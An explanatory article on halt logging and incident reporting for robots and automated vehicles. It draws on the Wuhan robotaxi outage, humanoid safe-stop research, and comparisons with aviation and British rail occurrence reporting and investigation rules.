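# Incident Reporting and Halt Logging for Robots and Embodied AI

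## What a robot halt is and what a record of it is for

A robot halt is any unplanned stop of a robot or automated vehicle during its task, whatever the cause. A factory arm may halt because a worker steps too close, a robotaxi (driverless taxi) because its software cannot interpret the road ahead, and a surgical arm because a joint develops a fault. Engineers call such machines embodied AI when they depend on artificial intelligence. As these machines move out of fenced factory cells into streets and hospitals, more of their halts happen among people who cannot tell what went wrong. Halt logging means keeping data about each stop, and incident reporting means telling someone outside the company about it, usually a public authority. Together they should let someone establish that the machine stopped, why it did, and whether the stop was safe.

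The cause of a halt can remain unknown to the public even when many people see it happen. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stalled in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. Some passengers were stuck in cars on overpasses and elevated roads for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026) in Fortune. Five months later, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

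### How a machine stops

A person triggers an emergency stop with a dedicated device, typically a red button, to avert danger. It helps only if someone sees the danger in time. In the manuals of the robot maker ABB, an emergency stop overrides every other control, cuts drive power to the motors and stays in force until someone resets it by hand. The machine's own safety system triggers a protective stop, for example when a sensor detects a person in the working area. According to ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, a copy of an ABB manual, the emergency stop only complements such safeguards and must not replace them.

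Some designers use these words differently. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes MammoBot, a two-armed research prototype that holds patients with weak upper bodies in position during breast X-rays. The patient can stop it by saying "stop", and the radiographer can stop it from the control screen. The designers call both protective stops, although a person triggers them. Anyone comparing two makers' counts of protective stops would first have to find out what each maker counts.

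IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that the company's factory arms use this stop when they exceed a safety limit or have a fault. Every joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop brings the arm to rest along its path and then cuts the power. Pressing the emergency button on the same arms triggers this stop. A category 2 stop brings the arm to rest under control and leaves the power on, so that the arm holds its position while, for example, a worker reaches into the guarded area.

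A log entry needs to record who or what triggered the stop as well as the stop category, because the category does not identify the trigger. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that ABB's emergency stops default to category 0 and Universal Robots' to category 1, and that the standard generally permits either. The standard makes an exception where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and the standstill is monitored.

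After an emergency stop, the machine must not restart by itself. On an ABB robot, the operator releases the button and then presses a second one to switch the motors on. After some protective stops, a robot that shares a workspace with people may resume automatically under defined conditions. The MammoBot requirements are stricter and call for a fresh check of the patient and a period of stability after an interruption before the arms may move. A manual reset also helps record-keeping because it brings a person to the machine who can note what they find there.

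A car in traffic needs a different kind of stop. When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should end in a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026) write in *Automated vehicles* that, under European Union rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave that state only after a human operator (on board or remote) or its own self-checks confirm that the cause is gone. A 2024 international standard, ISO 23793-1, always requires a human to take part. Kröger and Brettin found no rule on what should happen if the cause persists, or if the car is partly defective but could still reach a better place.

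### What causes a halt

People cause some halts, by pressing a button or, in a car, by interfering with the controls. Safety functions cause others when they work as intended. Faults such as a dead sensor, a software error or a failed power supply also cause halts, and so can a loss of communication, even a brief one in a radio dead spot. A system may also stop because fog or worn lane markings leave it without reliable information, or because of outside interference, such as an object on the road or a cyberattack. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for cars alone and do not claim to be complete. They group them by whether the car failed within the conditions its makers designed it for, reached the edge of those conditions, or met something the makers had not considered. The origin of the halt is probably more useful than this grouping to an operator deciding what to do next, because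 it indicates whether to send a mechanic, restore a network or call the police.

Several labels often fit the same halt. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the partial return of the Wuhan service, gives several explanations. One passenger's screen showed a "driving system" abnormality and promised help in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, he pressed the SOS button, and customer service told him it was a network fault. An industry insider thought the cars had probably run into an unexpected situation and triggered a safety self-check, which would be a deliberate strategy and not a malfunction. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days after the event, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which set off their minimal risk strategy. The commentary names no source for this, but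 if it is right, all four accounts could be true, because the network would have failed, the cars would have responded as their designers intended, and the result would have looked like a system failure from the pavement.

A robot that has already stopped can also acquire a second reason for staying stopped. Heavy traffic trapped dozens of Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco after the fireworks of 4 July 2026, and Waymo blamed the congestion (The Machine Record, 2026, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Some of the cars idled so long that their batteries ran flat and tow trucks had to fetch them (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A log with only one field for cause would leave out either the congestion or the flat batteries.

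Gao and colleagues make the same point with a robot that closes its gripper and misses the cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. The missed grasp is an outcome, and identifying its cause requires evidence from the separate components.

### When stopping is the danger

A minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe. Kröger and Brettin describe it as the state with the least risk in the situation at hand, which can still be more risk than anyone would accept. A car stopped on the hard shoulder of a motorway is usually at tolerable risk, but one stopped in a lane is not, because other vehicles approach it at high speed. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reported that one passenger's car stopped on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third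 Ring Road, and that online videos showed other vehicles had run into the back of some robotaxis.

Moving the car again carries risks too. The remote operator may lose the connection halfway, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have got used to a stationary obstacle may not expect it to pull out. Kröger and Brettin worked through five of their causes step by step, in two sessions with at most eight experts, and concluded that an operator may face a choice between two unacceptable options. The exercise was small and used no accident data, so it shows which dilemmas are possible but not how common they are. Kröger and Brettin's remedy is to act earlier, perhaps by keeping the car off any stretch of road where a stop would end in an unacceptable position. In China, a draft national standard completed in June 2026 would require the car's own system to handle the situation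 when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

A walking robot falls over when it loses power, whereas a fixed arm stands still. Machinery standards assume that a machine without power is safe, but a two-legged robot is safe only while its balancing software is running. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

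The four Siemens engineers built a work cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carried a small cube between two stations. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain, which detects anything that breaks its beams, guarded the open side. Breaking a beam or pressing the emergency button sent a signal to an industrial safety controller, which sent the robot a radio command to come to a balanced standstill. If the radio link failed, a watchdog timer ran out and stopped the robot. In every case, an operator had to clear the cause and acknowledge the stop before the robot could move again.

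Established methods can assess everything in this chain up to the radio command. Ding and colleagues cite a conventional Siemens emergency stop that ends in two switches which cut the power. Its calculated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one in 136 million hours. In the humanoid cell, balancing software replaces those switches, and nobody has a failure rate for it, so the engineers claim no certification for the system as a whole. They tentatively suggest stop category 1, although a stop that needs power throughout looks closer to category 2.

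Ding and colleagues' timing budget runs from when the light curtain's beam is broken to when the robot has stopped. The curtain takes 11 milliseconds, the input module 4 to 10, the controller 15 to 40, the radio 30 to 39 and reception on the robot 5 to 20. The robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. The worst case is about 1.1 seconds, but that assumes a working radio link. With the 192 milliseconds that the watchdog allows, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds.

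These fractions of a second determine how far the curtain must be from the hazard. The relevant standard sets the minimum distance at S = K × T + C, where K is a person's walking speed, taken as 1.6 metres per second, T is the total stopping time and C is an allowance for how far a body part can reach in before the curtain detects it. At 1.1 seconds, K × T is already 1.76 metres, which is more than the short side of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards the curtain at the same time. T also varies with the stride. A robot can brake quickly with both feet on the ground, but in mid-step it has to put its foot down first, and halting too abruptly can knock it over.

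Ding and colleagues cut the robot's communication in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These results are encouraging but limited evidence. By the formula Gao and colleagues give for tests without failures, they are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%. Ding and colleagues left a full stopping-distance curve and the rate of needless stops to a later study.

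Five months earlier, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, had asked whether the robot would survive if someone pressed the button right now. They define V(x) as the probability that a fixed fallback controller, started when the robot is in state x, brings it to a stable standing pose within a time limit and without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint beyond its limit. A state counts as stoppable if V(x) reaches a chosen threshold. Since nobody can calculate V for a humanoid, they trained a neural network to estimate it. They took states from ordinary runs, started the fallback controller from each one in a simulator and recorded whether the stop succeeded. Most states are easy, so their method, PRISM, samples more densely where the previous version of the network was wrong. If the estimate drops too low while the robot is working,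 the monitor can stop it before a safe stop becomes impossible.

In simulation, a network trained on 7,339 states using PRISM recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states and 94.3% of the safe ones. A network trained on about as many evenly spaced states recognised only 78.3% of the unsafe ones, and it took 12,564 such states to do slightly better than PRISM. In a separate test, higher floor friction cut the monitor's detection of unsafe states from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped in ways the training had not covered.

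On five new runs of a real G1, the monitor caught 94.1% of unsafe states but recognised only 70.0% of safe ones, so it would raise a false alarm in three out of ten safe states. Even sampling did nearly as well, catching 93.3% of unsafe states and recognising 77.3% of safe ones. The correct labels came from replaying the recorded states in the simulator, so the test measures agreement with simulated stops, not how often the real robot would have had an accident.

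Sun and colleagues argue that a cautious threshold, which catches more than 99% of unsafe states in simulation, satisfies SIL 2, one of the safety integrity levels that industry uses to rate protective systems. At that threshold, the monitor recognised only 62% of safe states. Ding and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, describe the monitor's output as "a probabilistic confidence rather than a certifiable guarantee". Their description seems sounder, because the 99% figure measures the share of unsafe states caught, not the rate of dangerous failures per hour, and it leaves out the sensors, computer and fallback controller that the stop depends on.

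### Log, report and investigation

The machine's log, which is used for diagnosis, is the time-stamped data that the machine and the equipment around it store, whether or not anyone is harmed. To split a stop into its stages, Ding and colleagues planned to combine traces from the safety controller, the robot's own log, radio network logs and high-speed video on a common clock. Ordinary operators will rarely have that much data. Logs also miss whatever nobody set them up to capture, such as a person helping outside the camera's view. The proposed "ethical black box" for robots would record the machine's decisions as well as the sensor data.

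A report is an account that a person or company sends to notify an authority of an event that has crossed a reporting threshold. The event may be an injury, a malfunction or, under California's robotaxi rules, a stop that lasts too long or requires someone to retrieve the car. Over time, reports also make it possible to compare companies and identify repeated faults that a single operator might mistake for bad luck.

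An investigation tries to explain the event using logs, reports and witnesses. A safety investigation does so to prevent a recurrence, and it stays separate from any inquiry into blame or liability.

The first reports of the Wuhan incident came from members of the public who phoned the police. On 2 April the city's transport bureau said that an investigation into the root cause was under way and that it would publish the findings. Baidu presumably has the logs. According to FintecDaily, by early September the company's cars were again taking passengers in some outer districts, and it had not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed.

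Whether an event needs a report often depends on how the rules classify it. In everyday safety language, an accident is an event that causes death, injury or damage. An incident disrupts or endangers an operation without necessarily harming anyone, though some laws use the word for accidents as well. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. A halt may be none of these. An arm that stops because a worker has stepped through a light curtain has worked as intended. In Wuhan, the cars that other vehicles ran into had accidents, and a car that stood untouched on the elevated ring road had at least a near miss. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor. Its entry *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) mentions blocked traffic and stranded passengers but no injuries. Under a rule that required reports only of injuries, none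 of the hundred cars would have needed one.

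## How aviation reports occurrences and protects those who report

European aviation law requires a report whenever an airline pilot abandons a take-off, even if the aircraft is undamaged and nobody aboard is hurt. A rejected take-off resembles a robot halt because in both cases the machine stops its task, often for a good reason, and a bystander cannot tell how great the danger was.

The duty to report comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015. It defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected, which covers everything from a crash to a minor fault. The argument for such a wide definition is that smaller incidents often precede accidents and reveal the same hazard, so an authority that hears only about crashes learns of it too late.

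### From the cockpit to the European repository

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (European Commission, 2015) lists the events that people in aviation must report. One entry is "Any rejected take-off", with no minimum speed or requirement of damage. Pilots must also report every activation of the automatic protections that keep an aircraft within its limits, even when those protections work as intended. A factory under the same rule would have to report each time an arm stopped because a worker had stepped through a light curtain. Many other entries apply only if the event endangered someone or could have done so. The list also includes significant malfunctions of flight recorders, so a failure to keep evidence must be reported even if nothing else went wrong.

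The preamble to the list includes remotely piloted aircraft, but a 2018 amendment exempted drones that need neither a certificate nor a declaration, unless the event kills or seriously injures someone or involves a crewed aircraft. The reporting threshold for these drones, the aircraft most like small robots, is therefore close to the injury rule that would not have required a report of the stalled cars in Wuhan.

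The duty to report falls on individuals as well as companies. The captain must report a rejected take-off, and if the captain cannot, the next crew member in the chain of command must do so. Air traffic controllers, mechanics, aircraft designers and ground handlers have the same duty in their own work. They have 72 hours from becoming aware of the occurrence, barring exceptional circumstances, and normally report to their employer. A driverless car has no captain, so a similar rule for robotaxis would have to name somebody else, perhaps the remote operator.

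The airline then has another 72 hours, counted from when it becomes aware of the event, to pass the details to the national authority. Companies that hold a certificate or approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) report to the agency instead. A report of a rejected take-off can therefore take six days to reach an authority. Countries may not shorten these deadlines on their own. EASA's guidance page *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?* gives a national 36-hour deadline as an example of what the regulation forbids.

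Companies and authorities must also run voluntary systems, for events that the list misses and for people whom it does not oblige to report.

Every stored report needs a headline, date, place, type of event, narrative and risk classification. Reports involving an aircraft also need details such as the serial number, the operator, the phase of flight and whether the weather played a part. The authority may enter "unknown" if nobody has supplied a fact, but it should avoid doing so and fill the gap later if it can. The common fields don't include the cause, which is sensible because few captains know it within three days, and the analysis comes afterwards.

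The airline carries out that analysis. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it has 30 days from the captain's report to send the authority any preliminary results and the action it plans to take. Final results should, in principle, follow within three months. An airline that finds no risk need not send a follow-up, but the authority can ask to see its analysis. The authority must intervene if a remedy looks inadequate.

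Meanwhile, the authority enters the report in a national database and, within 30 days of doing so, copies it to the European Central Repository. Regulators and safety investigators throughout the EU can search the repository online, which can help them recognize when similar events in different countries are part of the same problem. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020), a review of the first five years, found that countries sometimes uploaded reports that concerned another country without telling that country, which might then miss them.

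### Scoring what could have happened

A database that receives hundreds of thousands of new entries a year needs a way to rank them. Damage and injury are poor measures because most occurrences cause neither. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) therefore sets out the European Risk Classification Scheme, which scores how severe an accident each occurrence could have become and how close it came to becoming one. National authorities and EASA have had to apply the scheme since 1 January 2023, when the implementing rules published on EUR-Lex entered into force.

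Suppose an airliner with 150 passengers is accelerating down the runway when an airport vehicle drives onto it. The pilots see the vehicle and brake in time. The assessor first asks which accident was the worst likely outcome and how many people it could have killed. In this case, a runway collision could have killed more than 100 people, so the occurrence gets the letter X, the highest severity. The letters S, M and I stand for progressively fewer possible deaths, E for an accident with injuries only, and A for no likelihood of an accident.

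The assessor then asks what still stood between the event and that accident. The scheme has eight barriers in a fixed order, each with a weight:

1. design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure (5)
2. planning before the flight (2)
3. regulations and procedures (3)
4. people's awareness of the situation and their action (2)
5. warning systems and the response to them (3)
6. late recovery (1)
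7. protections that limit the outcome, including plain luck (1)
8. low energy, which counts only for ground damage, runway excursions and other injuries (1)

The score counts only the barrier that stopped the event and any later barriers still in place. It excludes earlier barriers because they failed. In the example, the pilots' awareness stopped the event (weight 2). If the airport had no warning system for such cases, the only later barriers were late recovery (weight 1) and luck (weight 1), so the weights add up to 4.

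If W is the sum of the weights, the barrier score b is half of W, rounded up. Here b is 2, so the event scores X2, which is in the red band for high risk. Each score also has a numerical value R, so that analysts can add up many events. The Commission prints these values in a table, which the following formula reproduces:

R = s × 10^(6 − b)

The factor s is 1 for X, 0.5 for S, 0.1 for M, 0.01 for I and 0.001 for E. Each point lost from the barrier score multiplies the risk by ten. For X2, R is 10,000. The table below compares this event with three variants, all invented.

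| Rejected take-off | Worst likely accident | Weights counted | Score | Band | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots see the vehicle in time; no warning system | Runway collision, over 100 deaths | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | X2 | Red | 10,000 |
| The same, but with a working warning system behind them | Runway collision, over 100 deaths | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | X4 | Yellow | 100 |
| Pilots see the vehicle late and stop just short of it | Runway collision, over 100 deaths | 1 + 1 = 2 | X1 | Red | 100,000 |
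| A warning light comes on at low speed | Aircraft leaves the runway, injuries only | 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 | E3 | Green | 1 |

All four aircraft stop undamaged and would rank equally in a count of injuries, but the scheme separates the mildest case from the most serious by a factor of 100,000.

These scores are less precise than they look. An assessor may count a barrier by assuming it remained, without evidence that it would have worked. In the second row, trusting the warning system lowers R from 10,000 to 100 and moves the event out of the red band. The scores are probably more useful for sorting reports than for measuring risk.

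In *European Risk Classification Sheme*, Pelchen-Medwed (2023), a risk manager at EASA, recommends using the scheme to sort events and suggests that investigators look first at those in the red band and the upper part of the yellow one. In a serious incident, only one barrier may have remained, and sometimes that barrier is luck.

### Who may see a report, and what they may do with it

A captain who reports a rejected take-off may be reporting their own mistake. The European Parliament and Council therefore restrict who learns the captain's name and how anyone may use the report.

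Each company must appoint someone to handle reports independently. Other staff may learn the names in a report only where an investigation absolutely requires it, and the national database must never contain them. De-identifying a report removes names and addresses, while anonymising it also removes the company's name and any detail that might identify a person. The distinction matters most in small companies, where, as the European Commission found, colleagues can often work out who was involved from the circumstances. If an operator has only four pilots, the date and phase of flight may be enough to identify one of them.

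Authorities and companies may use the information only for safety, not to attribute blame or liability. An employer may not penalise the person who reported or anyone mentioned in the report. A country may not use the report against these people in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. It also may not pursue unintentional breaches of the law that it knows about only because someone reported them.

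These protections put into law what aviation calls a just culture. People are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. For example, a captain who brakes for what turns out to be a false warning is not punished. Protection ends where there is wilful misconduct, or where someone has seriously disregarded an obvious risk and failed profoundly in their professional duty, causing foreseeable damage or seriously compromising safety. People also cannot gain protection by waiting for a colleague to report, because according to the preamble, someone who had a duty to report and deliberately did not should lose it.

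The protection also has gaps. National criminal law takes precedence over the ban on proceedings, and victims can still sue for damages. Each country must name a body to which employees can complain of unfair treatment, but by 2020 the European Commission had identified 11 countries that had not. At an industry workshop in 2019, only 4 of 31 participants knew of such a body in their own country, according to the Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021).

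Outsiders see very little of the data in the repository. Manufacturers, airlines, researchers and some others may request it, and individual pilots may request data about their own field of work. Journalists and passengers are not entitled to request any. By the end of 2019 the authorities had received only 86 requests, and they refused six. Each country publishes a yearly safety review with aggregated figures and trends, and may also publish anonymised reports.

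Two Dutch media companies tested these limits in 2018 by requesting information connected with flight MH17, which a missile of Russian origin had brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that confidentiality in such a case is justified and proportionate (*Disaster involving flight MH17*, press release, 2024). According to the text that IEU Monitoring reposted, authorities and courts may still release information on their own initiative if this is compatible with aviation safety.

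These protections encourage people to report candidly, but they also require the public to trust the authorities. Under similar rules, Baidu would have had to tell a Chinese regulator why its cars stopped in Wuhan, but its passengers might have learned no more than they did.

The model is also difficult to apply to robots because a robot's record of a halt consists mostly of automatic data. According to EASA, the regulation does not cover automatic sources such as flight data monitoring, in which airlines routinely analyse data from their aircraft. It protects information that people report, whether voluntarily or because they must. Sensors record data regardless, but fear of punishment may well stop a technician from explaining what the data mean.

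### Reports that go to NASA

A crash led the United States to create a voluntary reporting system. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

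The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a confidential reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has therefore received the reports since 1976 and runs what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system has collected more than two million reports.

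NASA's analysts read each report and may phone its author with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the date-stamped name section of the form to the author. After that, NASA can no longer tell who wrote the report. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

A pilot can use the returned slip to avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA later pursues the same event, though the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule. The pilot must have sent the report within 10 days, and the breach must have been inadvertent. The FAA does not waive the penalty if it has found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, or if the case involves a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

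A European captain has to report to an employer who will usually know who wrote the report, and relies on the law for protection from that employer. An American pilot can report to an agency that does not keep the pilot's name. The American system is also more open, since anyone can search the de-identified narratives online, whereas the European repository is closed to the public.

The American reports, however, are much less suitable for counting events. Reporting is voluntary, and pilots who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report, so the database probably overrepresents rule violations and underrepresents events that were nobody's fault. Nor can these reports replace compulsory ones. US operators must still notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of accidents and certain serious incidents, which do not include an ordinary rejected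 take-off.

### Investigation without blame

Some rejected take-offs count as serious incidents, which call for more than a report. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the worldwide rules for investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. The annex defines a serious incident as one in which there was a high probability of an accident, and its examples include a take-off that the crew aborts on a closed or occupied runway. The invented case of the airport vehicle would fit, so in the EU those involved would have to notify the safety investigation authority without delay and could not take the full 72 hours.

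The country where the event happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, since the regulator's decisions may be among the causes. In the United States, the NTSB is separate from the FAA and can criticise it. The EU's rail investigators work on the same principle.

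A safety investigation under Annex 13 does not assign blame or liability, but it does not rule out prosecution. The police may investigate the same event at the same time, as long as the two inquiries stay separate, and will often want the same evidence.

For this reason the annex protects certain records, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements to the investigators, private medical information and the investigators' own opinions. A country may release them for other purposes only if a designated authority, which may be a court, carries out a balancing test. If someone wants a record for legal proceedings, the authority must first be satisfied that no other evidence can settle a material fact. It then considers whether the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations.

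The authority should consider, for instance, why the record exists, what the applicant intends to do with it, and whether there are signs of gross negligence or criminal intent. The test guards against the risk that the next crew will refuse to talk if investigators hand this crew's statements to a prosecutor. Whatever the authority decides, the audio from a cockpit recording must not be made public.

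The test leaves much to national law and to the judgement of whoever applies it. The EU's rules on occurrence reports contain a similar compromise. They call for aviation authorities and the justice system to agree in advance on how to balance prosecution against the supply of safety information. When the European Commission evaluated the rules, it could find such agreements in only seven countries, so captains in most EU countries had no published agreement to consult before deciding how much to write. The Commission blamed a lack of guidance and resources, and the agreements being optional. However, the available information suggested that safety data had so far been used only for safety purposes.

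### What the recorders keep

People forget or leave out details, so investigators also rely on two event recorders in crash-resistant cases. The flight data recorder stores at least the last 25 hours of measurements, such as speed, altitude, engine power and the position of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' speech, radio traffic and background sounds such as alarms. On most American airliners it has kept only the last two hours, recording over the oldest sound. Proposals for robot recorders are modeled on these devices.

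A cockpit voice recorder that keeps only the last two hours of sound is adequate after a crash, because the impact usually cuts the power and stops the recording, but two hours is often too short when the aircraft survives. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely with 177 people on board, eight of whom had minor injuries. Nobody cut the power to the voice recorder in time, so it kept running on the ground and recorded over the whole emergency before investigators obtained it.

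The NTSB could still establish that the panel came off because Boeing's workers had opened it in the factory and not refitted its four bolts. But Boeing had no record of that work, and the factory's security footage from the time had been overwritten. Because the cockpit audio had been overwritten too, investigators had to reconstruct from interviews what the pilots heard and said to one another after the panel came off.

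The same thing had happened a year earlier. On 13 January 2023, a Delta Air Lines crew at New York's Kennedy airport rejected their take-off and braked hard because an American Airlines jet had crossed the runway ahead of them. Nobody was hurt, the American jet flew on to London, and the voice recorders on both aircraft overwrote the event. For near misses, retention time matters more than a strong casing, because the less damage an event does, the longer the machine is likely to keep running and overwriting the evidence.

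The NTSB had been calling for 25-hour voice recorders since 2018, and Europe already required them on new large airliners. In May 2024 the US Congress also required them, and gave airlines six years to retrofit their existing fleets. Longer recordings make the protections in Annex 13 more important, because 25 hours of cockpit conversation will include several flights on which nothing went wrong.

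### Does reporting prevent accidents?

The TWA crash is good evidence that an unshared warning can lead to deaths, but it is much harder to show that a reporting system has prevented any. In Europe, the number of new reports in the central repository rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. The European Commission found that growth in traffic only partly explained the increase. Over the period the Commission studied, the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect.

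The European Commission concluded only that the regulation had "likely made a certain contribution" to the fall in the accident rate, and even this may overstate its effect. The Commission's comparison assumes that without the regulation the rate would have stayed level from late 2015 onwards, but by its own account the rate had been falling since 2014, a year before the rules applied. European countries had also had compulsory reporting since a 2003 directive, and many airlines already analysed their own incidents. Training, aircraft design and air traffic control were changing at the same time, and the Commission admits that it cannot isolate the effect of reporting.

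Better evidence would trace specific reports to the remedies they led to. At the Commission's industry workshop, fewer than half of the participants said their analyses had led to preventive or corrective action, although nearly all had used them in other ways, such as for training. National authorities had taken few such actions because they had heavy workloads and were unsure what "analysis" meant.

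Nobody knows how many occurrences go unreported. In an online survey, 45 of 71 respondents believed that the system collected, or could collect, all the events that endanger safety, but national authorities made up a large share of the respondents. Companies and industry associations, which are closer to the events, said that some went unreported. Most countries also store compulsory and voluntary reports together, so the totals cannot be used to measure how well people comply with the requirement to report. A rising total may mean that there is more danger, or only that people have become more willing to report.

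The volume of reports also causes problems. Authorities told the European Commission that collecting, checking and entering reports, much of it by hand, left little time to analyse them. The risk scores may help identify the most serious events, but someone has to assign the scores first. The Commission expected new software to take over some of the work.

Of 25 industry representatives at the workshop, 23 said it was unclear what happened to a report once an authority had it. The Commission found that this lack of feedback and the effort of filling in the compulsory fields were weakening people's motivation to report.

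## How railways report, record and investigate stopped trains

In Britain, a train can stand outside a station for an hour without anyone having to tell the accident investigators, whereas European pilots must report every rejected take-off. Stopping is the safe response to most faults on a railway, because the signals hold the next train back. But in three British cases between 2017 and 2019, problems arose after the stop. A signalling computer restarted without some of its safety data, passengers climbed down beside a live rail, and drivers could not restart their trains.

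### The investigators and their powers

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) exists because of a 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London, which killed 31 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended an independent investigator, and RAIB started work in October 2005, according to Rail Professional's *Rail Accident Investigation Branch*. It is part of the Department for Transport but separate from the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates railway safety.

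Under the *Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003*, RAIB must investigate every serious railway accident, which broadly means a collision or derailment that kills someone, seriously injures at least five people or causes at least €2 million of damage. RAIB may also investigate less serious events, including near misses. None of the three British cases was a serious accident under this definition.

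RAIB's inspectors may enter railway property and neighbouring land, including houses. They may take evidence away, demand records and require people to answer questions. Refusing without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly misleading them, is an offence punishable by up to 51 weeks in prison. If someone else investigating the same event proposes a step that might be unwise, such as dismantling a damaged part, RAIB's chief inspector can decide whether it should go ahead.

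As in aviation, the investigators may not determine blame or liability. They may name a cause even if readers are likely to infer blame from it, and they need not wait for a trial to finish. Regulations under the act also prohibit disclosing certain evidence unless a court orders it. This protection probably matters more than it would under a voluntary system, because railway witnesses may not stay silent without a good reason.

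RAIB publishes its reports, so outsiders can read far more about a single railway incident than about an entry in Europe's aviation repository. But RAIB can only recommend changes. ORR must make sure companies consider the recommendations, and it must report to RAIB on what they did.

### Three deadlines for telling RAIB

*The Railways (Accident Investigation and Reporting) Regulations 2005* put the duty to notify on companies that run trains, manage tracks or maintain either. Individual drivers and signallers have no such duty, unlike pilots and air traffic controllers. The deadline depends on the type of event.

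| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
| Immediately, by the quickest means available | A death, or serious injuries to two or more people; a derailment on an open line; an event likely to suspend a service for more than six hours; an event that might have killed or seriously injured someone in slightly different conditions |
| As soon as practicable, and within three working days | A serious injury to one person; a train that accidentally comes apart; a failed axle or wheel |
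| Within ten days of the end of the month | A signalling failure that reduces safety; a train that passes a stop signal without permission; a fault that makes a level crossing less safe |

For the two shorter deadlines, the company gives the place, the time, the sequence of events, the weather, the vehicle numbers and an estimate of how many passengers were on board. It also names the staff responsible for moving the train. It may send missing details later. The monthly notice lists only dates, times and places, which can show that a fault keeps recurring at one location but not why. A company that fails to notify commits an offence. RAIB's *Notifying us of an accident* warns that any delay may lose important evidence.

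On most of the network, no reporting category is based only on how long a train has stood still. The exception is the Channel Tunnel, where companies must notify RAIB within three working days if a train makes an unscheduled stop of more than 30 minutes in a tunnel, and immediately if an incident leads passengers to evacuate a train. A 30-minute stop is more worrying under the sea than in open countryside, so it makes sense for the reporting threshold to depend on location. A similar rule for robotaxis might treat a stop on a motorway differently from one in a car park.

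Elsewhere, a stopped train must be reported only if it meets some other condition, and the broadest condition requires someone to judge what might have happened. The same kind of event can have different deadlines. A signalling failure goes in the monthly list if it only reduced safety, but it must be reported to RAIB immediately if it could easily have killed someone.

### Recorders and confidential reports

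Event recorders on trains typically log speed and braking. In the United States, federal regulation 49 CFR 229.135 requires a recorder in the leading locomotive of trains that run faster than 30 miles per hour, with some exceptions. The recorder must keep the most recent 48 hours of data, including speed, time, distance, throttle position and braking. A train can therefore stay in service for a while after a near miss before the recorder overwrites the data from it.

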